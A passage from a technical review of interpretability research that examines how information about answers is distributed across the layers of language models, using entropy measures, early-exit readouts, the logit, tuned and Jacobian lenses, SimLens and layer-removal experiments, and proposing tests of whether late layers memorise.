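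| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B | None | Matrix-based entropy | Averages over many tokens | About 80% and 85% |

Across several studies, the final layer of a decoder-only model is usually not the best one for reading out targets such as meaning and correctness, although the best layer may be only slightly better. Information about the current token also tends to decline towards the output. All three studies that measured this in models trained to predict the next token found a decline, although their results for the middle layers differ.

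The exact depth of a peak depends much more on the target and the measure. In Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have the same number of layers, intrinsic dimension was highest in the first half to two thirds of the network, the readout of correctness worked best at 65% of depth, and the entropy that Goel and colleagues measured peaked at about 85%. Entropy within a prompt was very low through most of the network. None of these results identifies a single layer at which the model as a whole is most informative.

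The generalization ridge is closest in depth to the entropy peaks that Goel and colleagues found, which were measured without a target. This may be a coincidence, because Chang and colleagues rescaled the states and compared different prompts. But their mutual information estimate can't exceed the matrix-based entropy of the states, so if that entropy collapses in the last layer, the estimate must collapse too, even if the states predict the next token well. Plotting the entropy of the states beside the information curve would show how much of the drop in late layers this limit could explain.

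## What does early-exit accuracy add to an information curve?

Early-exit accuracy gives a lower bound on the information a layer's state holds about the answer, and this bound doesn't depend on the distances between states. Low accuracy is much harder to interpret, because a state can hold the answer in a form the model's output layer can't decode. In the ridge study, accuracy and estimated information change at different layers. The information estimate halves at the last layer, where accuracy barely changes.

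### Reading a prediction before the last layer

To test an early exit after layer 20 of a 32-layer model, a researcher runs the planet question through the first 20 layers, takes the vector at the colon, and treats it as if it were the final one:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(hₗ))

Here norm is the normalisation that the model applies after its last layer, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and p holds the token probabilities. Researchers call this readout the logit lens, after the logits, the scores that go into the softmax. The early exit counts as correct if the top token is C. The early-exit accuracy at layer 20 is the share of correct exits over the test set. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) defines layer-wise accuracy the same way, with the last layer's classifier applied unchanged to every earlier layer.

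Early-exit accuracy depends on which answers are permitted. If the top token can be anything in the vocabulary, an early layer can easily score 0%, because its readout may be a fragment of an unrelated word. If the researcher compares only the scores for A, B, C and D, even a state with no information about planets will be right about 25% of the time.

### What accuracy guarantees

A state must carry at least as much information about the answer as any readout computed from it, by the data processing inequality. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on that information from the readout's error rate. In the earlier example of 95% accuracy on four-option questions, the state must hold at least 1.63 of the 2 bits. The bound holds for any readout, trained or untrained, provided that the researcher measures its accuracy on fresh data.

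Zero early-exit accuracy does not set an upper limit on how much information a layer has about the answer. Suppose a state has three coordinates, and at some layer it is (1, 0, 0.5) when the answer is A and (−1, 0, 0.5) when the answer is B. The output layer scores A by the second coordinate, B by the negative of the second, and the word "the" by the third. Both letters score 0 and "the" scores 0.5, so the readout is always "the" and the accuracy is 0%, even though the first coordinate identifies the answer perfectly. If the next layer moves that value into the second coordinate, accuracy rises to 100% without any gain in information.

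Training can align earlier layers with the output layer. *Tracing Representation Progression* describes a method that applies one shared classifier after every layer and minimises the average error across layers. In an image classifier trained this way, early layers were substantially more accurate than in a conventionally trained one. Part of this gain may come from the model computing the answer in earlier layers, but the result still shows that an accuracy curve depends on whether the model was trained to make its early layers readable.

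### Accuracy and estimates in the ridge study

Chang and colleagues report early-exit accuracy beside their information estimates for GPT-2 Small, which they fine-tuned on an artificial arithmetic task. Each sequence has ten elements, each pairing a signal number with a random noise number. The signal rises by a fixed step and wraps around at a modulus. For example, with a modulus of 13 and a step of 2, if the first nine signals are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 0, 2 and 4, the model should predict 6. They trained the model only on modulus 13 and used other moduli between 5 and 25 for the out-of-distribution sequences.

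The last column of the table shows the result of applying Fano's inequality to the overall accuracy. The calculation assumes that half of the test sequences use modulus 13 and the rest are spread evenly over the other moduli, so the entropy of the answer is about 2.84 nats.

| Layer | Estimated information | Overall accuracy (%) | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) | Guaranteed information (nats) |
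|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.0776–0.1275 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.1552 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.2594 | 19.45 | 0 | 40.7 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.2937 | 20.60 | 0.6 | 42.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3295 | 64.25 | 72.9 | 56.9 | 1.05 |
| 11 | 0.3296 | 71.65 | 100 | 42.9 | 1.34 |
| 12 | 0.1501 | 70.45 | 100 | 41.4 | 1.29 |

Between layers 10 and 11, the estimate is flat, but out-of-distribution accuracy falls by 14 points and in-distribution accuracy rises by 27. Between layers 11 and 12, the estimate falls by more than half, but out-of-distribution accuracy falls by only 1.5 points and in-distribution accuracy stays at 100%. The figures are consistent with 1,000 test sequences of each kind, which would give the out-of-distribution accuracies a standard error of about 1.6 points. At that sample size, the 14-point drop is far too large to be chance, but the 1.5-point drop could easily be.

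Chang and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution performance declines beyond the ridge. Their definition, taken literally, puts the ridge at layer 11 by a margin of 0.0001, but most of the decline has already happened by then. The conclusion fits only if layer 10 is the ridge. Estimates from 50 to 100 test examples can't separate the two layers, so they aren't enough on their own to decide where to stop the model for unfamiliar inputs.

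In the in-distribution sequences, all 13 answers are equally likely, so perfect decoding at the last two layers, 11 and 12, means that the state at each holds exactly ln 13, or about 2.56 nats, of information about the answer. After 1,000 correct answers in a row, a true error rate above about 0.3% is implausible, and even at that rate the state would still hold at least 2.54 nats.

On the mixed test set, the error rate is 28.35% at layer 11 and 29.55% at layer 12. With 25 possible answers, the most uncertainty that can remain is

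- layer 11: h(0.2835) + 0.2835 ln 24 = 1.50 nats
- layer 12: h(0.2955) + 0.2955 ln 24 = 1.55 nats

The guaranteed information therefore falls by only about 0.05 nats, whatever the entropy of the answer. Between layers 10 and 11, where the estimate didn't change, the guarantee rises by 0.29 nats.

Fano's inequality gives only a minimum for the information, so it allows a larger loss on the out-of-distribution sequences. But half of the test set lost nothing, and accuracy on the other half hardly changed, so the halving of the estimate can't be read as a matching loss of Shannon information. The estimator's sensitivity to the spacing of the states is a simpler explanation. Normalisation might also contribute. If Chang and colleagues took the layer-12 states after the final normalisation and the others before it, that step alone could have changed their similarities. They don't say whether they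 did this, or whether they normalised the states before each early exit.

The guarantee is zero at layers 8 and 9, even though the readout gets about 40% of the out-of-distribution sequences right. This is because Fano's inequality allows for the worst case, in which all 24 other answers remain equally likely after a wrong readout.

The in-distribution accuracy of zero at layer 8 is odd, since guessing a number below 13 at random would be right 7.7% of the time. The task's design may explain it. Because 13 is prime, the first 13 signals in a modulus-13 sequence are all different, so the correct answer never occurs among the nine signals in the prompt. Sequences with other moduli often start to repeat within nine steps. If the moduli and step sizes are evenly distributed, the answer has already appeared in about 49% of the out-of-distribution sequences. A readout that copied an earlier signal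 could therefore score 0% on modulus 13 and over 40% on the rest, which is close to what layers 8 and 9 achieve.

This explanation is a conjecture, but it would be easy to check by scoring repeating and non-repeating sequences separately. If it is right, much of the out-of-distribution accuracy at these layers comes from repetition rather than a general ability to do modular arithmetic. Copying alone couldn't account for the 56.9% at layer 10.

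The drop after layer 10 also shows that later layers can overturn a correct early prediction. *Tracing Representation Progression* argues that once a layer gets an input right, later layers tend to keep the same answer, because the states move steadily closer to the final one. In the ridge study, however, the model got at least 14% of the out-of-distribution sequences right at layer 10 and wrong at layer 11. Stopping at layer 10 would avoid these errors but lower overall accuracy from 70.45% to 64.25%, because the model would get more than a quarter of the in-distribution sequences wrong.

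### The tuned lens: a learned map

If early layers store the answer in different coordinates from the last layer, we can translate the state before decoding it. The tuned lens does this with a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, trained to make the resulting probabilities match those of the last layer, whether or not the model's output is correct.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the tuned lens with two alternatives, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens matched the model's final prediction best at every depth, but in the first third of the network its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant vector. When they removed it, the two readouts became nearly identical. That vector is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any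 of them. Estimates of usable information subtract a similar contribution, that of the best constant guess.

At greater depths, the tuned lens can output an answer before the model has computed it. One prompt required the model to identify the planet Mars and then give its colour. The tuned lens gave "red" from a depth of 38 onwards, while a different lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues think that the tuned lens detects early signs of what kind of word is coming and outputs the most likely word of that kind. Such a correct guess still implies that the state contains some information, but it doesn't show when the model computed the answer.

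Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, chose the logit lens over the tuned lens for a related reason: a map trained to match the last layer absorbs some of the later layers' computation. A trained map can also fail on unfamiliar data. In *SimLens*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a tuned lens for LLaMA-7B on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its best layer reached 70.6% accuracy on ARC but only 52.6% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where another readout of the same model's states reached 84.9%. A tuned lens could therefore have low accuracy on out-of-distribution data even when the layer's states are no less informative.

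### The Jacobian lens: an averaged derivative

The other lens in the Mars example is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how a tiny change in each coordinate of an intermediate state would change each coordinate of a final state. They compute

Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t]

where t is the position of the intermediate state and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average runs over positions and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens. To read a state, they multiply it by Jₗ and then apply the usual normalisation and unembedding. The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ leaves the state unchanged.

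The average is meant to find words that a state makes the model more likely to produce at some point, not necessarily next. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top readout was "orange" over a range of layers, then switched to "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers.

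This pattern held more generally. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts were noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. They became coherent from a depth of about 38. Their accuracy at predicting the next token was near zero in the early layers, rose slowly through the middle, and jumped in the last few, from a depth of about 92. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens matched the final output even less well than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they wanted to see intermediate ideas. But for an information curve, low accuracy with this lens would be especially weak evidence that a layer lacks information about the next token.

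Gurnee and colleagues note that the first third could be noisy because early states have no readable content of this kind, or because the lens fails there. To look for a real change in the model, they fed it blends of two country names and measured, without any lens, how close each state was to the state for either country alone. In early layers, the state shifted smoothly as they changed the blend. From a depth of about 38, it stayed near the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So the model's processing changes at about the depth where the readouts become coherent.

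There is also evidence that the lens itself works less well in early layers. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that the averaged Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction when the states follow a Gaussian distribution:

E[J(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Here f is the function that the remaining layers compute, averaged over later positions. When the states aren't Gaussian, the two sides can differ greatly. For example, if the remaining layers compute h³ from a single coordinate h, the derivative is 3h². When h has a standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the best linear slope are both 3. When h clusters tightly around −1 and +1, the average derivative is still about 3 but the best linear slope is about 1, so the lens would exaggerate the effect threefold.

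A further error arises because no linear map can reproduce a nonlinear function. Yan and colleagues found that both errors were smaller in the layers of Qwen3-8B closer to the output. They also found that, in later layers, a state's strongest effects were increasingly on the output at its own position, which fits the late switch to the next token.

### SimLens: the remaining layers on two tokens

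SimLens runs the later layers instead of approximating them with a matrix. At layer l it keeps only the states of the start token and the last token of the prompt, and passes them through the rest of the model. If it kept every token, this would be the original model, and accuracy would be the same at every layer. With the other tokens dropped, the result depends on what the last-token state already holds, because the start token comes before the question and can't supply the answer.

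SimLens can be far more accurate than direct decoding. For LLaMA-7B on BoolQ, Ma and colleagues report 84.9% accuracy with SimLens at layer 16 of 32, compared with 0.0% with direct decoding at the same layer. If yes and no were equally common, 84.9% accuracy would mean that the layer's state carries at least 0.39 bits of information about the answer, even though direct decoding never produced the right word. On ARC, SimLens accuracy rose above chance at layer 14 and matched the full model by layer 18, whereas logit lens accuracy began to rise only at layer 21. A linear probe also recovered the answer much earlier than the logit lens.

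SimLens accuracy also depends on more than information. On HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, removing the start token cut LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 43.6% to 23.5%. The start token contains no information about the question, so removing it didn't change the information about the answer. The later layers probably need the token to work normally, since models often direct much of their attention to the first token.

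Ma and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on the tasks, and SimLens had a smaller advantage in newer models. For Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models, they compared only the scores of the possible answers. In that comparison, SimLens at its best layer was between 1.1 points worse and 0.7 points better than the logit lens at its best layer, although SimLens still did better at middle depths.

In these newer models, the best logit-lens accuracy was usually within half a point of the full model's. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on BoolQ, where the logit lens reached 71.9% at layer 29 but the full model reached only 63.0%. Accuracy can therefore peak before the last layer, as the estimated information does in the ridge study, but a drop this large was unusual in these tests.

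A layer's SimLens score also reflects processing by later layers. A high score at layer 16 means that the remaining layers can turn that layer's state into an answer without using the question again, even if the answer isn't fully formed there.

### Early exits in recent models

Early exits have become less useful in many newer models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* tests an idealised version that uses the final scores to choose where to exit, which no practical system could do because it wouldn't have them in advance. For each token, the system stops at the first layer whose scores are similar enough to the final ones. The study searches for the similarity threshold that skips the most layers while losing no more than about 5 points of accuracy.

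Even so, on the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama 2 7B could skip only 4.69% of its layers, or about 1.5 of 32 per token. Llama 3 8B could skip 0.18%, or about one layer every 17 tokens, and Qwen2-7B could skip none. One exception to the trend is GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025. It could skip 7.26%, more than the older Llama 2. Each test used 100 prompts, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

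The decline seems to develop during training. In early checkpoints of Pythia-12B, similarity to the final output grew almost in proportion to depth. By the end of training, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose in the later ones. In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning shifted the rise to even later layers. The study's suitability score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of layers skipped with similarity to the final output. Llama 3 8B scored 0.46, and a version of it trained for early exit scored 0.54.

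These results could mean that newer models reach their answers later, or that their middle layers hold the answers in a form that the output layer can't read. Early-exit accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations.

### What a probe can read and the output layer can't

Dai and colleagues compared the two quantities in Tulu 2 7B, using worked solutions to mathematics problems. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the next token of the solution and also applied the logit lens. They scored both against a constant guess, as in estimates of usable information. The probe's score was positive in early layers and grew with depth until it levelled off. The logit lens started out worse than the constant guess and caught up in later layers. Much of the rise in an early-exit curve can therefore come from a change in the format of information that was already available to a linear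 decoder.

The two scores also responded differently to further training. In one set of experiments, Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning designed to reveal whether a text had been in a model's training data. This training lowered the logit-lens score by as much as 0.83 nats in later layers, while the probe's score changed by no more than 0.10 nats.

Another experiment trained Qwen2-7B by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 54.9% to 71.8%. The probe's score changed by less than 0.03 nats at the reported layers from 8 to 24. The logit-lens score for the reference solutions rose by 0.22 nats at layer 16 but fell by 0.53 nats at the last layer, perhaps because the model now assigned higher probability to its own wording than to that of the reference solutions. A late fall in a logit-lens curve therefore needn't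 mean that the model has become less capable.

Dai and colleagues call the logit-lens score "used information". The name overstates the measurement, which shows only what the output layer can read. The researchers also expect the probe to score lower than the logit lens at the last layer because of restrictions on the probe.

A lens may still help researchers decide where to train a probe. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) define the "loudness" of a topic as the logarithm of the total probability that the Jacobian lens gives to a list of related words. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the models reasoned through simple mazes, using direction words such as "left" and "up". They then trained probes to predict which of four moves the model would choose if its reasoning stopped at the point being probed.

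The probes were more accurate where the signal for direction words was stronger. In GPT-OSS-20B, they were 12 to 16 points more accurate at the token positions with the strongest signal than at random positions, at every layer. This held when Dimofte and colleagues excluded direction words in the text and the two tokens on either side of each, so the probes weren't just detecting those written words.

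Loudness was less useful for choosing a layer. It peaked at layer 15 in GPT-OSS-20B and fell sharply in the final layers, but probe accuracy hardly changed between layers 11 and 20. A linear probe was most accurate at layer 17, with 81.8% accuracy compared with 80.0% at layer 15. Choosing a middle layer would have worked about as well.

At layer 15, where the linear probe was right 80.0% of the time, the Jacobian lens predicted the move with only 26.6% accuracy, barely above the chance level of 25%. The lens showed that the state concerned direction but not which direction the model would choose. The study is still in progress and covers only two models, but the gap suggests that a lens's accuracy shouldn't be treated as a measure of what a layer holds. If the ridge study had included a linear probe at each layer, the probe's accuracy could have shown whether the zeros before layer 7 mean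 that the answer was absent or that it was present but unreadable.

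## Does the fall after the peak mean that late layers memorise?

The fall after the peak is weak evidence of memorisation. Removing or weakening certain layers can improve performance on unfamiliar data, but those layers are often not the last ones. The same effect also appears in a small model that never saw the same training example twice. In the ridge study, the information estimate falls most at a layer that barely changes accuracy.

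### What each reading predicts

Chang and colleagues think that layers up to the ridge build features that transfer to new kinds of data, while layers past it fit the training distribution at the expense of transfer. They call this late processing memorisation, which could mean that a layer stores the answers to particular training examples, or that it applies a rule that works for every example from the training distribution, seen or unseen, but fails elsewhere. GPT-2 Small learned the arithmetic task only on modulus 13, so "wrap around at 13" would be such a rule. If the last signal is 8 and the step is 6, the rule gives 1, but the right answer for modulus 17 is 14.

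Late layers could also be doing something that involves neither kind of memorisation. They might convert an answer the model has already computed into the coordinates that the unembedding reads, which would fit the Jacobian lens's late switch to the next token. They might sharpen the prediction by giving more probability to the token that already ranks first. Or they might change the states in a way that lowers the matrix-based estimate without affecting the prediction, for example by adding a vector that the output layer ignores.

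The table shows how late layers should change the accuracy of a direct readout in each case.

| What late layers do | Training examples | New examples from the same distribution | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store training examples | Higher | Little change | Little change or lower |
| Apply rules specific to the distribution | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Convert the answer to output coordinates | Higher | Higher | Higher |
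| Sharpen the prediction | No change | No change | No change |
| Change only the geometry | No change | No change | No change |

Training new probes and measuring the model's loss would also help. A new probe could read the answer both before and after the conversion, and sharpening would change the loss even though accuracy stayed the same.

In the ridge study, accuracy rose on new modulus-13 sequences and fell on other moduli from layer 10 to layer 11, as we would expect if the model were using distribution-specific rules. From layer 11 to layer 12, the information estimate halved but neither accuracy changed much, which fits sharpening or a change in geometry better than it fits distribution-specific rules.

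Another of Chang and colleagues' results counts against the memorisation reading. When they deliberately overfitted Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense questions, the estimate rose again in the final layers, which they attributed to memorisation. If memorising raises the estimate, a fall can hardly be a sign of it. They suggest that before overfitting, the top layers still behave largely as they did after pretraining, following general patterns of text that have little to do with the task.

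The estimate also fell in late layers when pretrained models wrote news summaries without fine-tuning on the task, so memorised fine-tuning examples can't be the general cause. The target was the entire reference summary, and a late state that mostly encodes the next word could easily resemble it less, whether or not the model has memorised anything.

### The residual-scaling test

To test the hypothesis by intervention, Chang and colleagues gave each layer a multiplier that makes its update larger or smaller:

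hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + βₗ · uₗ

Here uₗ is the layer's combined attention and feed-forward update, and βₗ can't be negative. They started from a fine-tuned model, froze all its weights and set every multiplier to 1. They then trained only the multipliers, once on in-distribution data and once on shifted data. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so they fitted 12 numbers. For the arithmetic task, the two datasets used modulus 13 and modulus 17.

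The last layers received less weight on the shifted data than on the in-distribution data. The same happened on CLUTRR, a set of short stories from which the model must infer how two family members are related. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on the arithmetic task, where the final multipliers were similar for both moduli. Chang and colleagues think the task was too easy for that model to show a difference.

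The test changes the model's computation, so it is better evidence about what layers do than an information curve. It supports the claim that the model fits the shifted data better with relatively smaller updates from the last layers. But the hypothesis also predicts that suppressing these layers improves out-of-distribution generalisation, and the reported result is the set of multipliers, not the resulting accuracy.

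Sharpening could produce the same multipliers. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a late layer raises the probability of the model's preferred answer from 0.7 to 0.99 without changing which answer it prefers. On in-distribution data, where the model is always right, the layer cuts the average loss from 0.36 to 0.01 nats. On shifted data, where the model is right half the time, the layer raises the loss from 0.78 to 2.31 nats because it makes the model more confident in its wrong answers. Training the multipliers to reduce the loss would strengthen this layer in the first case and weaken it in the second, although neither change would affect accuracy. GPT-2 Small already answered every modulus-13 test sequence correctly, so its in-distribution multipliers could probably improve little except confidence.

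Even if the last layers make answers worse under shift, they may not be storing particular examples. A layer that wraps every sum at 13 should get less weight on modulus-17 data, even if it has stored no training sequences. The multipliers were also fitted to labelled examples of the shifted task, so they reflect how best to adapt the model to that task. Anything that suits modulus 13 better than modulus 17 would lose weight, whether or not it came from memorisation.

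The arithmetic task is poorly suited to detecting memorised answers. With modulus 13, there are 13 starting values and 12 step sizes, so only 156 signal sequences are possible. The training set had 10,000 examples, so the model saw each sequence about 64 times on average, with different noise numbers. A lookup table with 156 entries and real modular arithmetic would both score 100% on the in-distribution test.

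On CLUTRR, the comparison changes two things at once. Chang and colleagues fitted the in-distribution multipliers on the stories used to fine-tune the model, and the shifted multipliers on new stories. For the GPT-2 models, the new stories also had different numbers of clauses. A third set of multipliers, fitted on new stories with the original numbers of clauses, would show how much of the difference comes from the model having seen the stories before.

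Chang and colleagues also cite attention as a sign of a shift towards memorisation. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, attention to the correct option in a commonsense question peaked at 0.246 in layer 17 and dropped to 0.007 in the last layer. But the drop fits conversion at least as well, because once the model has copied the answer to the last position, further attention to the option is less useful.

### Which layers are worth removing?

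Setting a layer's multiplier to zero removes the layer. TALE (task-aware layer elimination), a method used by Naim and colleagues, deletes layers one at a time, each time choosing the removal that gives the best validation accuracy on a given task. It stops when every further removal would leave accuracy more than 8% below the original.

TALE doesn't mostly cut layers from the end of the network, as it would if the last layers were generally the ones that hurt accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate version left out the final layer, layer 32, on only two of nine tasks. On hard arithmetic word problems, the best single layer to remove was layer 3. On each of the other eight tasks, TALE removed at least one layer between 19 and 23.

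These layers are close to where the ridge study places the peak. Chang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, which adds explanations to the questions of CommonsenseQA. Attention to the correct option was highest at layer 21, which they say coincides with the information peak. On CommonsenseQA, TALE removed layers 19, 23 and 28, on both sides of that peak, and kept the last four. The comparison isn't exact, because Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the task while Naim and colleagues used the standard instruction-tuned version. The removals also raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, depending on the data split. Still, the result doesn't suggest a clean division between useful layers before the peak and harmful ones after it.

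Naim and colleagues also estimated how much information about the answer each layer held. They name MINE as the estimator in the main text but describe a trained classifier in the appendix. Either way, the estimate depends on what a trained network can extract from the states. The estimate dropped sharply at several layers, and after TALE removed its chosen layers, it rose at the next layer. Exact information should be the same with and without those layers, so the answer had probably become easier to extract.

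When Naim and colleagues removed every layer at which the estimate drops, performance became very poor. TALE had kept some of those layers, presumably because later layers depended on what they did. A layer can make the answer harder for a classifier to read while preparing the state for the next step of the model's computation.

Conversely, *TAPIOCA*, a follow-up paper by Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), reports that TALE removed some layers at which estimated information had risen. It concludes that mutual information doesn't explain which removals help. The paper gives no count of the removed layers where the estimate rose, so it's hard to tell how weak the relationship is. But together, the two results mean that a drop in the estimate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a removal to improve accuracy.

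### Does removal help only under shift?

Sharma and colleagues argue that removing layers improves accuracy only on data unlike what the model has adapted to. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The fine-tuned model scored 87.5% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and removing any layer lowered the score. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU, removing layers 10, 21, 22, 24 and 25 while keeping the last seven layers raised accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%.

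This fits distribution-specific processing, but the distributions may differ in little more than the form of the answer. The specialist had learned to write out a solution and end with the result, whereas MMLU asks it to choose from four options. On MATH500, Naim and colleagues measured 44% for the unspecialised model, even with eight worked examples in the prompt. Differences in the evaluation may explain part of the gap between that score and the specialist's, but so might overlap between the fine-tuning problems and the test. If there was overlap, the in-distribution result would partly measure memorised problems, and it would be unsurprising that every layer seemed useful.

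The earlier TALE experiments don't fit the claim well either. After Naim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic word problems, removing two layers still raised its accuracy on such problems from 42.7% to 50.9%. On Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, removing seven layers from a fine-tuned model raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.7%. Incomplete adaptation to these tasks during fine-tuning might explain the gains. But without an independent way to measure adaptation, "in-distribution" just means any data on which removing layers doesn't help.

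Small models trained from scratch avoid this problem because the training distribution is known exactly. Sharma and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers to infer a function from examples of its inputs and outputs and apply it to a new input. In one experiment, the functions were straight lines with coefficients between −1 and 1. Removing layers never reduced the error on test functions from the same range or from a range 1.5 times as wide. At 1.6 times, removing layer 7 reduced the error by 6%, and at three times, removing layers 7, 10 and 11 reduced it by 20%.

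This is the best evidence that layers can reduce performance under shift without having memorised examples. The training program generated new random functions and inputs at every step, so there was no fixed set of examples to store. The model could only learn procedures suited to the range of functions used in training, and some of the layers that later reduced performance under shift were near the end of the network. A language model trained repeatedly on the same text may well memorise too, but a drop in performance under shift can't show that it has.

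The improvement was also small compared with the damage from the shift. At three times the training range, removing the three layers lowered the mean squared error from about 0.75 to 0.60, while the error on the original range was 0.000008. The surplus layers therefore did not cause most of the failure.

Other models also contain layers that help on one kind of data and hurt on another. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed single layers from several models and measured the change in accuracy. Removing layer 23 made Mistral about 25% better on mathematics instructions but about 6% worse on coding ones. Calling such layers memorising would be misleading, because whether they help depends on the input.

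### The geometric account

According to Sharma and colleagues, each layer works best on states arranged as they were for the data the model adapted to. Shifted inputs produce states with different lengths, distances and directions of variation. Some layers amplify the difference, so later layers receive states they can't process properly. Removing the amplifying layers moves the states back towards the original arrangement.

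In the mathematics specialist, they measured the median distance between the last token's state and the states of the earlier tokens, averaged over 200 prompts. From layer 14 onwards, the distances were larger for MMLU than for MATH500, and removing the five layers brought the two curves much closer together. On this account, if a shift instead made the states too similar, removing layers would have to increase the distances to help.

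A layer can affect two kinds of input very differently. Sharma and colleagues approximated the effect of layer 3 with a matrix, fitted separately to MMLU questions on mathematics and on religion. For mathematics, the matrix typically made a state 1.22 times as long, with changes spread over many directions. For religion, it made a state 8.49 times as long, almost entirely along one direction. Yet TALE kept layer 3 and removed layer 25, which lengthened the religion states by only about 9%. The size of the distortion therefore doesn't predict which layers to remove.

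In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues tried to undo a layer's effect instead of removing the layer. They fitted a matrix to layer 24 of the specialist and inserted its inverse just after the layer. Accuracy on MMLU mathematics rose from 36.0% to 37.5%, compared with 37.8% when they removed the layer. When they repeated the procedure through all five layers, the total gain was 3.1 points, much less than the 7.4 points from removing all five.

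The inverse is meant to return the state to roughly what it was before the layer acted, so inserting it is much like removing the layer. This intervention shows that a linear map can capture much of the harmful effect, but it can't show that the harm lies in the geometry, because the inverse would also undo a distribution-specific rule. Inserting the inverse of a layer that TALE kept would be a useful comparison, since it shouldn't help if the account is right.

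Sharma and colleagues also turned one layer down gradually, using a multiplier like those in the ridge study but without fitting it. As the multiplier went from 1 to 0, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 38.9%, with one small reversal. Each reported accuracy matches a whole number of correct answers out of 270, the number of questions in MMLU's high-school mathematics test. If they used that test, the rise amounts to six questions, too few to establish a steady trend.

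Geometry can be a poor guide to how much a layer matters. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a layer can leave the direction of its input almost unchanged and still be essential, because later layers may amplify a tiny change. They also found that layer 16 of the OLMo model changed the direction of its input very little, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

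The geometric account also does not yet explain the ridge. Sharma and colleagues measured distances between tokens within a prompt, whereas the matrix-based estimate uses distances between the last-token states of different prompts. A layer could spread out the tokens within every prompt while moving all the last-token states closer together. Connecting the two would require computing both measures on the same prompts and checking whether removing a layer changes them together.

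### An experiment to separate the readings

A better test would plant examples that a model can answer only by memorising them. In the arithmetic task, one could choose 200 training sequences, give each a random wrong answer, and repeat them until the model learns those answers. The signals would point to the correct answer, so the model would have to recognise the particular noise numbers to give the planted answer. A second model would get the same training without the planted examples. Both models should also train on only some of the 156 modulus-13 signal sequences, with the rest held back to test whether they have learned arithmetic or a lookup table.

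The next step would be to weaken one layer at a time, without fitting any multipliers, and measure accuracy on the planted examples, new modulus-13 sequences and modulus-17 sequences. If late layers store examples, weakening them should reduce accuracy mainly on the planted ones. If they apply a rule specific to modulus 13, weakening them should, in both models, reduce accuracy on new modulus-13 sequences and raise it on modulus-17 sequences.

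Probes at each layer would detect conversion, because they could still recover the answer from the state before the weakened layer. Rescaling the final scores by a single constant, chosen separately for each dataset, would test for sharpening. If this removes the changes in loss, the layer was mainly affecting confidence. If the information estimate changes but accuracy, loss and probe results don't, the cause is geometry.

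Comparing the two models' information curves would then test whether memorisation causes the fall. If it does, the fall should be deeper in the model with planted examples and deepen as more are added. The overfitting result suggests that the opposite might happen.

Random wrong answers may not be stored in the same layers as ordinary memorised text, so the experiment also needs a more natural version. One could split a set of real questions into two halves and fine-tune a separate copy of a language model on each half. Every question would then be familiar to one copy and new to the other, so differences in difficulty could not explain the result. If weakening the late layers hurts each copy only on the half it was trained on, those layers hold something about the particular questions. If it hurts both copies equally on both halves, those layers have learned something about questions of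 that kind.

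## Does the layer with the most information do the computation?

The layer with the most information often doesn't do the computation. Experiments that change a model's internal states have found layers where the answer is easy to decode but has no effect on the output, and others that strongly affect the output even though the answer is hard to decode there. In some models the most informative layers are also the most influential, so an information curve can still suggest where to look for a computation. But to show that a layer does the computation, researchers have to change its internal state and see whether the output changes.

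### Four claims about one layer

Suppose a probe can read the letter C from the colon's state after layer 20 of a 32-layer model that is answering the planet question. This result is easy to confuse with stronger ones:

1. The answer can be decoded after layer 20.
2. Layer 20 is the first layer after which it can be decoded.
3. Layer 20 produced the answer.
4. Later layers use it.

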